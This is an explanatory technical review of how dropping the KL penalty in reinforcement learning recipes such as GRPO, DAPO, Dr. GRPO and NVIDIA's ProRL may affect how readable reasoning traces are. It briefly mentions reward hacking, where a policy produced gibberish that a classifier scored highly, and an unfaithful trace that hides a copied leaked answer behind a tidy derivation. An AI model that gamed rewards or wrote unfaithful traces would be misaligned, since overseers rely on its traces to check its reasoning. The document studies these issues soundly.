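# Removing the KL penalty in open reinforcement learning recipes: effects on the readability of reasoning traces

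## What the KL penalty does and what counts as a readable trace

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it gives an answer. People read the trace to check how the model got to its answer. Developers build such models largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem several times, a program compares each final answer with the known solution, and training raises the probability of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the successful attempts. A reward that depends only on the final answer is called an outcome reward.

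Many research groups have published open recipes for reinforcement learning, with enough code, data and settings for others to repeat the work. Many of these recipes drop or weaken the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, a term that discourages the model from giving tokens different probabilities than a frozen copy of itself does. The copy is usually taken at the start of training. Because it writes mostly ordinary text, a model trained without the penalty might drift into traces that nobody can follow, but few of the groups measured whether this happened.

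### The objective

Most open recipes start from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model in training is the policy, π, seen as a probability distribution over the next token. For each question the policy writes a group of G responses, each consisting of a trace and an answer. Token t of response i contributes the quantity

$$J_{i,t}=\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

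and training adjusts the policy to maximise the average of J, taken first over the tokens of each response, then over the G responses in the group, and then over the questions.

The group-relative advantage A_i is the reward of response i minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If half the group is right, each right response has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. If one response in sixteen is right, it gets about +3.9 and the others about −0.26. Every token in a response receives the same advantage, so a stray Chinese word in an English derivation becomes more likely when the final answer is right and less likely when it is wrong, regardless of whether the word affected the answer. When the whole group is right, all the advantages are zero and only the KL term changes the policy.

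The ratio ρ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the sample. Clipping removes the gain from pushing this ratio outside a band around 1, usually with ε = 0.2. *DAPO* (2025), a recipe from ByteDance Seed and Tsinghua University, gives the example of a token at probability 0.01, which has room to rise to 0.012, and a token at 0.9, whose nominal ceiling of 1.08 has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1. Clipping limits how far the policy moves in each round of sampling but not how far it moves over the whole of training, because the policy used for comparison is updated between rounds. A token that starts at 0.001 and gains 20 per cent in every round passes 0.5 in the thirty-fifth round.

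The last term limits how far the policy moves from the reference model, π_ref, which stays frozen while the policy trains. The KL coefficient β sets the strength of this penalty. Some recipes reset the reference during training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), for instance, describes periodically replacing it with the latest policy, which returns the penalty to zero.

GRPO also changed where the penalty enters. In Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older algorithm GRPO is based on, developers subtract a per-token penalty from the reward. These penalties add up over the response, which *DeepSeek-R1* notes may implicitly discourage long responses. GRPO puts the penalty directly in the objective, outside the advantage.

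### One token, worked through

GRPO does not compute the full divergence, which would require a sum over every possible text. It estimates the divergence from the tokens that the policy actually wrote, with the formula

$$\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi}-\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi}-1$$

which is zero when the two probabilities agree and positive otherwise. Suppose the policy gives some token a probability of 0.5 in a context where the reference gives it 0.001. The ratio is 0.002, its natural logarithm is about −6.2, and the estimate comes to 0.002 + 6.2 − 1, or about 5.2. This is a large disagreement: the policy writes the token every second time, the reference once in a thousand. The charge depends on β.

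| KL coefficient β | Charge on this token | Share of an advantage of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 0.05% |
| 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.5% |
| 0.02 | 0.10 | 10% |

At the coefficient of 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* the charge would be about 0.21.

Even these figures flatter the penalty somewhat. The slope of the objective moves the model's weights, and its value does not. The slope of the estimate, taken with respect to the logarithm of the token's probability, is 1 minus the ratio: 0.998 in the example, and never more than 1 however far the policy climbs above the reference. The penalty therefore pushes this token down with a force of about β, while an advantage of 1 pushes it up with a force of 1. (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, showed that differentiating the estimate in this way also gives a biased gradient.)

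Even a small β can affect some features of a trace. A β of 0.001 will not stop the rise of a token that helps the model reach the right answer, because that token has a positive advantage on average. But many features make no difference to the answer, such as whether a connective is in English or Chinese. For these, the pushes from right and wrong responses cancel on average, leaving random variation, and the penalty is the only steady force. If each push were independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, the penalty's accumulated effect would match the typical random variation after roughly 2,500 pushes at β = 0.02 and roughly a million at β = 0.001. This is a crude model of training, but it suggests why the difference between a weak penalty and none may be hard to detect in a short run.

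### Two purposes from training on human preferences

The KL penalty predates reasoning models and came into common use with reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that method, people compare two or more texts, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained against the reward model's scores. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, gave several reasons for including the penalty. It keeps the policy's output varied and within the range of texts on which the reward model's scores are valid. In their style tasks, the policy continued a passage of fiction and people judged whether the continuation was cheerful or vivid. The researchers relied on the KL term, rather than these judgements, "to encourage coherence and topicality".

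In one experiment, they also removed the KL penalty and replaced the human judges with a classifier that scored how positive a text was. The policy produced strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily" regardless of the passage it was continuing, and the classifier rated them 99.97 per cent positive. Adding a bonus for entropy, which rewards the policy for keeping the next-token probabilities spread out, only made the gibberish more varied. With the penalty in place, they could control how far the policy moved from its starting point. Letting it move further raised the reward but made the samples less natural.

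The penalty in that work was tight by later standards. For the sentiment task with human judges, Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β during training to hold the divergence at 10 nats (units based on the natural logarithm) over a whole 24-token continuation. A single token like the one in the example above, with probabilities of 0.5 against 0.001, has a log-ratio of 6.2 nats, more than half of that allowance.

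Later writers often treat coherence and reward-model validity as a single concern. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) describes the penalty as a guard against poor or unnatural language that the reward model scores highly, and calls this reward hacking. Others separate the two. Shah and colleagues list language drift, over-optimisation of the reward and the forgetting of earlier abilities as distinct problems, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, describes the reference model as both a language prior and a trust region. An accident at OpenAI in 2019 suggests that the distinction is right. Ziegler and colleagues report that a bug flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, and that the resulting model wrote fluent, natural language whose content was as bad as possible by the labellers' instructions.

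The separation matters because the case for removing the penalty from reasoning models concerns the reward. A learned reward model's scores become unreliable on unfamiliar texts, but a program that compares a final answer with the correct one has this problem much less, if at all. *DAPO* uses such a program and justifies dropping the penalty on the grounds that a reasoning model moves far from its starting point anyway. Neither argument addresses whether the penalty is needed to keep the text coherent. That need may be even greater for reasoning models, because an outcome reward ignores the trace, whereas the sentiment classifier at least took the text as its input.

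There is a more exact way to put the point. Ziegler and colleagues give the form of the best possible policy under a penalised reward r, with ρ here standing for the reference model:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{opt}}(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \rho(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

*Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) describes this as Bayesian inference, with the reference as the prior and the reward as the evidence. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, two responses that both reach the right answer get the same exponential factor, so their relative odds stay the same as in the reference. If the reference is a thousand times more likely to write a clean derivation than a garbled one that ends in the same correct answer, the best penalised policy is too, for any β above zero. At β = 0, every policy that always answers correctly scores the same, whether or not its traces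 are readable.

This result applies to a finished optimisation, and real runs stop well short of one. GRPO also rescales its rewards within each group and follows a biased gradient, so it does not aim at exactly this optimum. The formula still gives a reason to expect that any effect the penalty has on coherence is positive, but it does not indicate how large that effect would be.

The 2019 gibberish is also weak evidence about the size of the effect. A sentiment classifier can give nonsense a top score, but a reasoning model's later tokens and answer depend on the earlier tokens in its trace. A policy that filled its traces with "easily easily easily" would presumably get most hard problems wrong. The outcome reward therefore protects some of the trace indirectly, and the drift to look for is drift that doesn't affect accuracy.

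### Kinds of unreadable trace

A trace is readable to the extent that a person with the relevant background can follow it. Traces can be hard to follow in different ways, and a measure that detects one may miss another.

Language mixing, a switch between human languages within one trace, is the easiest failure to count. Language-identification software can label each sentence or word, or a program can count characters outside the alphabet of the question. The character count misses a mixture of English and French, which share an alphabet. The identification software needs some running text and can mislabel formulas and variable names.

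Nonsense tokens are words or fragments that have no meaning a reader can discern in context. Perplexity under the reference model detects them fairly well. It is e raised to the average negative log probability that the reference model assigns to each token of the trace. A high value means the reference model would rarely have written that text.

Repetition ranges from a doubled word to a paragraph that loops until the trace reaches the length limit. Ziegler and colleagues measured it in their summaries by the share of n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that occur more than once. In mathematics, a count of long verbatim repeats is safer, because a sound derivation restates its equation many times. Perplexity is not useful for detecting repetition and can even make a repetitive trace look like very ordinary text, because once a sentence has repeated a few times, the next repeat is highly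 predictable.

Over-compression is harder to measure, because each word may be in the dictionary and each step correct. The policy drops verbs and articles, abbreviates names, and skips steps, so the trace resembles private notes. Rough proxies include the share of words that are forms of "to be", which falls as sentences lose their verbs. Total length does not work as a proxy, because a very long trace can consist of very clipped sentences.

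An LLM judge, a second language model that grades each trace against a written scale, can in principle cover all four. But a model that handles Chinese and English equally well may rate a mixed-language trace as clear when a person would not, so the instructions have to ask how readable the trace is to a human, and someone has to compare a sample of the grades with human ones.

Perplexity has another drawback in studies of the KL penalty. The penalty discourages the policy from writing text that is improbable under the reference model, and perplexity under that model measures how improbable the text is. A run without the penalty will therefore tend to score worse almost by construction. The worse score confirms that the penalty was working, but it doesn't show whether people would have trouble reading the traces.

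Naturalness is different from readability. Text is natural if it is likely under the distribution of ordinary text, and the reference model serves as a proxy for that distribution. A bilingual student's hurried notes are natural in this sense, because people write such notes and models train on them, but a stranger may not be able to follow them. A derivation in short numbered sentences, with every step justified, is easy to follow, but a base model would seldom write one. The KL penalty acts only on naturalness, as defined by the reference model. If the reference model already mixes languages when it works on mathematics, a strong penalty will help preserve the mixing.

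Faithfulness is separate from readability. A trace is faithful if it describes what the model actually does to reach its answer. Suppose the prompt contains a leaked solution, and the model copies the number and then writes a tidy textbook derivation that ends in it. That trace is readable but unfaithful. A clipped trace written half in Chinese is hard to read, but it is faithful if every line contributes to the answer. The KL penalty compares token probabilities and doesn't measure whether the written steps produced the answer. A study that finds an effect of β on either faithfulness or readability has therefore not shown an effect on the other.

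### The comparison that would settle it

Isolating the causal effect of the KL penalty on readability requires comparing traces from two training runs that differ only in β. The runs must share the same starting model, problems, reward, clipping band, length limit, number of updates and policy on resetting the reference. Published recipes rarely allow this comparison, because their designers change several things at once to get a better model. Some of the other changes plausibly affect readability too. *DAPO* reports, for example, that overlong responses often contain gibberish and repeated words, and that GRPO fails to penalise these patterns effectively because it averages the objective within each response before averaging across responses. A recipe that changed this averaging and removed the KL penalty at the same time could produce cleaner traces than before, but the improvement would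 not be evidence that the KL penalty was useless.

Comparing one run with the KL penalty to one run without it is also not enough, since the two might differ in readability only because of their random seeds. Ziegler and colleagues found that models trained with the same β but different seeds sometimes ended up at quite different distances from the reference model, so they began adjusting β during training.

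The results also depend on when the two runs are compared. If the run without a penalty learns faster, then after the same number of updates it will also have changed more in every other respect, and its traces may be longer because it has begun to solve harder problems. Comparing the runs at equal accuracy removes some of that difference, but one model will then have had more training than the other. A careful study would report both comparisons and score all the traces, including those that hit the length limit or ended in a wrong answer, since loops and nonsense are likely to be more common in those.

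## DAPO and Dr. GRPO: removal without a test

DAPO and Dr. GRPO, released four days apart in March 2025, supplied the standard arguments for setting the KL coefficient β to zero. Neither paper reports a pair of runs that differ only in the KL penalty or a readability score for its trained models' traces, though both contain observations that bear indirectly on readability. Both recipes also changed how GRPO averages over long and short responses, which could itself affect readability.

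### DAPO's case for dropping the penalty

*DAPO*, from ByteDance and Tsinghua, trained Qwen2.5-32B, a base model that had learned to continue text but had not yet been separately trained as an assistant. Its first run with plain GRPO scored 30 per cent on AIME 2024, a set of thirty competition problems with whole-number answers. DeepSeek had reached 47 per cent from the same base model. *DAPO* attributes the gap to collapsing entropy, noisy rewards and unstable training, and its changes to the recipe raised the score to 50 per cent.

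DAPO discusses the KL penalty in one short paragraph. It contrasts training on human preferences, where the goal is to adjust the model's behaviour without moving it too far from its starting point, with training reasoning models, which diverge from that point anyway. DAPO doesn't report how far its own model diverged or compare runs with and without the penalty.

The team presents four other changes as the core of the recipe. Clip-Higher raises the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28, so unlikely tokens can gain probability faster. A token that starts at 0.001 and makes the largest permitted gain every round passes 0.5 in round 26 instead of round 35. Dynamic Sampling discards each question on which all sixteen responses are right or all are wrong, and draws new questions until the batch is full. Token-Level Loss replaces GRPO's averaging within each response. Overlong Reward Shaping deals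 with responses that approach or reach the length limit, and the team tried two versions. Overlong Filtering leaves truncated responses out of the update. Soft Overlong Punishment starts to lower the reward at 16,384 tokens and takes off a full point by 20,480. A right answer earns +1 and a wrong one −1, so a right answer of 18,432 tokens receives 0.5.

Some of these changes do work that a KL penalty might otherwise have done. The penalty term splits into two parts:

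$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\beta\,H(\pi)+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big]$$

The first part is a bonus for entropy, H, and the second penalizes the policy for writing text to which the reference model assigns low probability. In principle, the penalty therefore discourages both entropy collapse and gibberish. DAPO addresses the collapse with Clip-Higher, and long, garbled responses with the new averaging and the length penalty. These methods may well work better than a weak KL penalty, but DAPO does not compare them with one.

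Dynamic Sampling would also have weakened the KL penalty if the team had kept it, because the method discards the questions on which only the penalty would have moved the policy.

### The ablation table

An ablation is an experiment that adds or removes one component of a method at a time to see what each contributes. *DAPO* includes a table of ablation results on AIME 2024, in which each score is the average of 32 attempts at the whole test. The developers of verl, the open training library DAPO was built on, later reran three of the table's configurations and published the runs in verl's *Recipe* (2025).

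| Configuration | *DAPO* | verl's reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 | |
| + Overlong Filtering | 36 | |
| + Clip-Higher | 38 | |
| + Soft Overlong Punishment | 41 | 44 |
| + Token-Level Loss | 42 | 50 |
| + Dynamic Sampling (full DAPO) | 50 | 52 |

Removing the KL penalty is not one of the five steps. When *DAPO* appeared in the main track of NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, its abstract still credited "four key techniques" and did not mention removing the penalty.

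It is also unclear from the paper whether the plain GRPO run at the top of the table had a penalty. The paper's formula for GRPO includes one, and the team writes only that it excludes the term from its own algorithm. If the baseline had no penalty, neither did any other run in the table, and the table provides no evidence about the effect of removing it. If the baseline had one, the team must have dropped it at one of the five steps, and the gain at that step is partly due to a change that isn't listed in that row.

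One more row in the table probably wouldn't have settled much, even for accuracy, because the reproduction runs differ so much from the paper's. Token-Level Loss adds 1 point in the paper and 6 in the reproduction, while Dynamic Sampling adds 8 in the paper and 2 in the reproduction. The reproduction run that scored 44 used different hardware and an older software version than the other two, which may explain part of the difference. The table also isn't strictly cumulative. It lists Overlong Filtering as the first addition, but according to verl, most of the paper's experiments, including the best one, ran without it. The configuration with everything except Dynamic Sampling scored 42 in the paper and 50 in the reproduction, so a change in β would need a large effect to be distinguishable from that variation.

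### What DAPO reports about gibberish

The team mentions garbled text twice. They first write that GRPO's averaging fails to penalise the gibberish in overlong responses, and that this failure makes entropy and response length rise in an unhealthy way. Later, in a passage on training dynamics, they write that excessively high entropy often comes with gibberish and repetitive generation.

DAPO thus attributes the gibberish to loss averaging and entropy, and does not discuss the missing KL penalty as a possible cause. It does not report what share of the long samples contained gibberish, what the gibberish looked like, or whether it became rarer after the change in averaging. It plots entropy and response length for both kinds of averaging, and reports that the token-level version made training more stable and the growth in length healthier.

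The order of the ablation suggests another explanation. Clip-Higher comes two rows before Token-Level Loss, so the runs where the team saw problems with the old averaging probably already had the wider clipping band. They may also have had no KL penalty. Either change would make it easier for improbable tokens to spread, and the averaging might have been harmless without these changes. The paper has no run that would separate these possibilities.

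During training, the team monitored response length, reward, entropy and the average probability that the policy gave to its own tokens. High entropy can be a sign that traces are unreadable because sampling is too random. Entropy does not help detect a policy that has settled into a private shorthand or into loops, because such a policy has low entropy and gives its own tokens high probability. The team used length and validation accuracy to judge whether an experiment was deteriorating, but these would miss any drift in readability that left the answers correct and did not lengthen the traces.

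The closest thing to direct evidence is two traces in the case studies, which the team chose to show that the model had learned to check its own work. In one, about a tetrahedron, the model sets up coordinates, then stops with "However, wait a moment" and reconsiders the angle between two planes. In the other, about how many residents of a town own all four listed items, the model gets 54.75, rejects it because a number of people must be whole, and starts again with a different way of counting. Both traces are in ordinary English with standard notation that a person who knows the mathematics could follow. So a policy trained without the penalty can produce readable traces at 32 billion parameters. But these are excerpts from only two responses, when each training step produced 8,192, and the team selected them for another purpose.

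### How averaging changes the pressure on gibberish

GRPO averages within each response first, so every response has the same total weight, and each token in a longer response counts for less. Suppose a group contains a right answer of 1,000 tokens, a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens in ordinary prose, and a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens of gibberish. The group needs a right answer because otherwise all the advantages would be zero. The right answer has an advantage of about +1.41, and each wrong one has about −0.71. These advantages enter the update with the following weights.

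| Response | Tokens | Weight per token in GRPO | Weight per token in DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, ordinary prose | 1,000 | 1/3,000 | 1/12,000 |
| Wrong, ordinary prose | 1,000 | 1/3,000 | 1/12,000 |
| Wrong, gibberish | 10,000 | 1/30,000 | 1/12,000 |

Under GRPO, training pushes each gibberish token down only a tenth as hard as each token of the short wrong answer. DAPO divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so all tokens count equally. The push against each gibberish token becomes 2.5 times as strong as before, and the share of the total weight that falls on the gibberish response rises from a third to five sixths. (In verl's implementation the average runs over a whole mini-batch, so one long response dominates less.)

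GRPO's averaging can also make wrong answers longer, through its effect on the token that ends a response. *Recent reasoning research*, a review of both recipes in the language-model newsletter Interconnects, points out that this token occurs once in every response and that its weight depends on the response's length. In the example, GRPO discourages stopping after 1,000 tokens of a wrong answer ten times as strongly as stopping after 10,000, so a policy that is going to be wrong anyway is penalized less for stopping later.

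The new averaging works against gibberish only when the answer is wrong. If the 10,000 garbled tokens end in the right answer, the change reinforces each of them 2.5 times as strongly as before. *DAPO* states more generally that the token-level loss encourages patterns that raise the reward and suppresses patterns that lower it, equally in responses of any length.

Later work casts some doubt on whether token-level averaging keeps traces clean. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a trillion-parameter model, using a token-level loss in the first stage to encourage longer reasoning. They report that this loss eventually made traces excessively long, with redundant steps and circular logic, so they went back to averaging within each response to control length. The first stage had a KL penalty, which did not prevent the excess length and repetition, but without a matching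 run that lacked the penalty, we can't tell whether it reduced them. The two reports don't have to conflict. Token-level averaging gives long responses more influence whether they are right or wrong, so it should discourage length where most long responses fail, as garbled ones presumably do, and encourage it where most succeed.

### Dr. GRPO

The second recipe, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), comes from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Liu and colleagues start from an objective with a KL penalty, then drop the penalty. Their main reason is that a rule-based verifier (a program that checks the answer), unlike a learned reward model, doesn't lose accuracy as the policy moves away from the reference, so they see no need to hold the policy back. Removing the penalty also saves the memory and computation that the reference model uses. For a 32-billion-parameter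 model stored at two bytes per parameter, that is 64 gigabytes, plus a pass of the reference model over every sampled token. They also say that removal may improve performance, citing *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025), a recipe whose runs with and without KL terms were compared on benchmark scores and response length.

The Dr. GRPO paper assumes β = 0 throughout. Its experiments compare Dr. GRPO with GRPO, but under that assumption neither method has a KL penalty, so the results show the effect of other changes.

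Dr. GRPO divides by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens the model may generate, instead of by response length. In the example above, this gives every token equal weight, as DAPO's averaging does, but a long response no longer reduces the weight of the others in its group. Dr. GRPO also stops dividing the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With sixteen responses and rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation is 0.5 when half are right and about 0.24 when only one is. GRPO thus multiplies the signal by 2 in the first case and by about 4.1 in the second. Liu and colleagues regard this extra weight on very hard and very easy questions as a bias. Interconnects questions whether it is one, since a single right answer among many wrong ones may be what the model needs to learn from.

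In their main comparison of GRPO and Dr. GRPO, Liu and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-1.5B base model on questions from MATH, a collection of school competition problems, with a reward of 1 if the response contained the right final answer and 0 otherwise. Responses grew longer as the reward rose under both methods, but only GRPO's kept growing after the reward began to level off. On five mathematics benchmarks, the wrong answers from the model trained with Dr. GRPO were substantially shorter. Its final accuracy was no better, as Interconnects notes.

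Shorter wrong answers may well contain fewer loops, but length alone doesn't show this. A model can use fewer tokens by ending a loop earlier, giving up on a hopeless approach, or dropping verbs and skipping steps. Dropping verbs and skipping steps would make the traces harder to read even though the measured result improved.

Another measurement in the same paper is a reason for caution in attributing the length of wrong answers to GRPO. Liu and colleagues compared DeepSeek-V3-Base with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the model that DeepSeek trained from it with GRPO. The average length of wrong answers rose from 1,039 characters in the base model to 8,206 after training, while that of right answers rose from 621 to 4,965. The ratio of wrong to right length hardly changed, from 1.67 to 1.65. This is not a clean test, because the questions a model still gets wrong after training are harder, and they suggest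 that difficulty explains why wrong answers are longer. Still, if GRPO strongly favored length in wrong answers, the ratio should have risen.

Liu and colleagues came close to measuring readability. To study how often models reflect on their own work, they had GPT-4o-mini sort responses into categories, including one for responses that were off-topic, nonsensical, incoherent, overly repetitive or without logical reasoning. Much of the study was on base models, and they do not report the share of responses in that category for the models they trained themselves. That share would have been a crude measure, since the category mixes incoherent language with bad logic and irrelevance, but it would have given some idea of how often a model trained at β = 0 produces text that nobody could follow.

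The Dr. GRPO team's best-known model would have been a lenient test of whether reasoning stays readable without the KL penalty. It was trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and scored 43.3 per cent on AIME 2024. The base model can handle only about 4,000 tokens of context, so the team limited responses to 3,000 tokens in the evaluation. *DAPO* found gibberish in excessively long samples, under a limit of 20,480 tokens, and a response limited to 3,000 has much less room to degenerate in that way.

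### What the two arguments cover

The argument in *DAPO* has two conflicting interpretations. It can mean that the policy will diverge with or without the penalty, in which case removing the penalty only saves computation. It can also mean that divergence is desirable and the penalty limits it. Removing the penalty might then affect the wording of the traces as well as the accuracy of the answers.

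The limited evidence favours the second version. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a run in which a penalty with β = 0.001 pulled a policy that had already moved away from its reference back towards it, until the divergence was close to zero. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* compared training with and without KL terms and found that models trained without them scored higher on benchmarks and wrote longer responses. The penalty must have made a difference in both cases.

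In theory, a policy can become accurate without diverging very far from the reference model. Suppose the reference model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, and another policy always solves it, writing exactly what the reference model writes when it succeeds. The policy's divergence from the reference is the natural logarithm of 1,000, or about 6.9 nats for the whole response, regardless of its length. In Liu and colleagues' objective, with β = 0.001, the penalty would be about 0.007, against a reward of nearly 1. If the reference model succeeded only once in a million attempts, the divergence would be 13.8 nats. Training does not find this ideal policy, because the number of samples is limited and an update made for one problem changes the model's behaviour on others. Divergence far beyond these figures therefore comes from the training process and is not necessary for correct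 answers. Some of it may help the model learn, and some may be changes of style that do not improve accuracy.

Researchers disagree about how much new behaviour the policy has to acquire. The DAPO team saw virtually no checking or reflection early in training and regarded its later appearance as a new mode of reasoning. Liu and colleagues found phrases such as "double-check" and "verify again" in responses from Qwen2.5 base models before any reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek-V3-Base interrupted a calculation with "Wait, I'm overthinking". If the reference model already reflects at a modest frequency, training can make reflection common without moving the policy far from that model.

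The verifier argument is sounder on its own terms, but it concerns only the accuracy of the reward. Liu and colleagues don't discuss whether the text needs the penalty to stay readable. The guidance in verl's documentation has the same focus. It states that larger values of β curb reward hacking but reduce exploration.

Even when the reward is accurate, a policy can keep changing and earning more reward without getting better at mathematics. *DAPO* reports that the final reward on the training problems often had little correlation with accuracy on the validation problems, and attributes this to overfitting. Some of the changes in the text could therefore serve no purpose, although overfitted traces need not be unreadable.

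Practitioners also disagree about which models the arguments apply to. Interconnects accepts removal for base models, which have to change a great deal to become reasoning models, but thinks the penalty could still help when training starts from a model already tuned to follow instructions. NVIDIA researchers have made a similar reply. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang and colleagues did the opposite. They kept the penalty to stabilise training from the base model, then removed it when training a distilled model that already reasoned well, because they considered that model a strong starting point and thought the constraint would limit exploration. Both positions are reasonable as views about learning, but the penalty's value for readability depends on how the reference model writes. If the reference already produces clear reasoning, the penalty has something worth preserving, which favours keeping it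 in the case where Tang and colleagues removed it.

Setting β = 0 soon became common. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate DeepSeek's results, lists SRPO and Xiaomi's MiMo among the other recipes without a KL loss, and Light-R1 and Logic-RL among those that kept one.

### Why a comparison with plain GRPO does not isolate the penalty

Comparing the traces of a GRPO model with those of a DAPO or Dr. GRPO model would not isolate the effect of the KL penalty, because the recipes also differ in several other ways.

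| | GRPO with penalty | DAPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Yes | No | No |
| Divisor for each token's term | Length of its response | Tokens in the group | A constant |
| Advantage divided by standard deviation | Yes | Yes | No |
| Clipping band | Symmetric | 0.8 to 1.28 | Symmetric |
| Reward lowered for long responses | No | Yes | No |
| Questions with all answers right or all wrong | Kept | Replaced | Kept |

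Dr. GRPO is closer to plain GRPO than DAPO is, but it also changes the length normalisation when it removes the KL penalty. DAPO's penalty for long responses also discourages loops. *Ring-Zero* has the same problem within a single training run, because Tang and colleagues removed the KL penalty and changed the averaging at the same point, between the first and second stages.

The two changes also interact. In GRPO the penalty sits inside the average over each response, so the division by length shrinks it too. In the group of three responses above, the penalty on each token of the 10,000-token gibberish has a tenth of its weight on each token of the shorter responses. GRPO therefore penalizes each token least in very long samples, which is where the DAPO team found gibberish. If they had kept the penalty and changed only the averaging, its weight on each gibberish token in the example would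 have risen by a factor of 2.5, as the weight of the advantage did. A penalty that has little effect under GRPO's averaging might therefore have more under DAPO's.

Interconnects suggests that the older practice of averaging within each response is useful with a KL penalty, because one very odd token can produce an enormous penalty, and the averaging keeps that from affecting every other token in the batch. A team that drops the penalty has one less reason to average this way, so it is not surprising that the two changes appear together.

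GRPO divides advantages by the group's standard deviation and Dr. GRPO does not, which also changes how strong a given β is relative to the reward. With rewards of 0 and 1, when half of a group's answers are right, GRPO gives the right ones an advantage of 1 and Dr. GRPO gives them 0.5. A penalty with the same β would then be twice as strong in Dr. GRPO. With one right answer in sixteen, it would be about four times as strong, so a β that is weak in one recipe is not necessarily weak in another.

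In the settings guide for the verl library, the KL loss is on for GRPO and off for DAPO, so switching recipes also changes the penalty. The library averages over all tokens by default, so a run labeled GRPO may already use DAPO's averaging. Comparing two published models therefore requires checking their configuration files, because the algorithm's name doesn't establish whether a run used the KL penalty or how it averaged the loss.

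The missing experiment could be done with existing methods. The KL loss is a single switch in verl, and the guide suggests starting with a coefficient of about 0.001. Repeating a full DAPO run would take a lot of hardware, since the reproduction that scored 52 used 128 GPUs. Dr. GRPO needs much less. Liu and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter model in 27 hours on eight GPUs. Four runs with the penalty and four without, each with its own random seed, would take about nine days on the same machine, plus the extra time for the reference model. However, these runs would only show what happens to traces of a few thousand tokens.

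## NVIDIA's prolonged training: a weak penalty with resets

NVIDIA's work on prolonged reinforcement learning, known as ProRL, borrowed DAPO's clipping and sampling changes but, unlike DAPO, kept a small KL penalty. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argued for the penalty in *Scaling Up RL*, and weakened it by replacing the reference model several times during training. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) also lists KL regularisation and resets among ProRL's stability measures.

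### Eight runs from a distilled model

The NVIDIA team started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate the traces of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The smaller model could already write long, orderly reasoning. The team trained it on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, and used programs to check the results.

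The KL coefficient β was 0.0001, and the clipping band was 0.8 to 1.4. The policy generated sixteen responses per question at a sampling temperature of 1.2. Training took about 16,000 GPU hours, or three weeks of continuous running on 32 GPUs.

These settings favour unusual tokens. A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities before sampling, so in a choice between two tokens, one with a probability of 0.001 comes up about three times as often at 1.2 as at 1. The clipping band lets a token's probability rise by up to 40 per cent per round. A token that starts at 0.001 could pass 0.5 in round 19, compared with round 26 under DAPO's limit. The KL penalty counters this, but only very weakly at this β.

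*Scaling Up RL* describes the training as eight consecutive runs, each a response to problems in the one before.

| Run | Main change | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Four kinds of problem, limit of about 8,000 tokens | Scores rose, then became unstable and fell |
| 2 | Reset, same settings | Scores rose, length stayed fairly stable |
| 3 | Instruction-following problems added | Length jumped because of repeated answers |
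| 4–5 | Lower reward for responses that did not end properly | Length fell modestly, scores levelled off |
| 6–7 | 32 responses per question, two resets | Length and scores rose |
| 8 | Limit of about 16,000 tokens, 16 responses per question | Small gains on hard mathematics, larger ones elsewhere |

The team released the result as Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B. Its average score was 14.7 percentage points above the starting model's in mathematics, 13.9 in coding and 54.8 on logic puzzles. Part of the logic puzzle gain came from learning to put answers inside the tags that the checker required.

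### How a fixed reference can stall training

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, gives the coefficient that determines how hard training pushes on each token. For a token that clipping leaves alone, it is

$$\rho A+\beta\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi}-1\right)$$

The first term comes from the reward and the second from the penalty. The second is zero while the two models agree and grows in size as the policy moves away.

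Suppose that after some weeks the policy diverges from the reference by an average of 0.2 nats per token, over responses of 5,000 tokens. That makes 1,000 nats per response, and at β = 0.0001 the total charge is 0.1. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, this is worth ten percentage points of accuracy. (The comparison treats reward and penalty as totals for a whole response and ignores GRPO's rescaling of rewards.)

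Early in training, an update that adds 100 nats of KL divergence might also add ten points of accuracy. The penalty grows by 0.01 and the reward by 0.1, so the update raises the objective. Later, when large gains are harder to find, another 100 nats might add only half a point. The penalty still grows by 0.01 but the reward grows by only 0.005, so the update lowers the objective even though it improves accuracy. This is how a small penalty can come to dominate the loss, as *Scaling Up RL* puts it, without any change in β.

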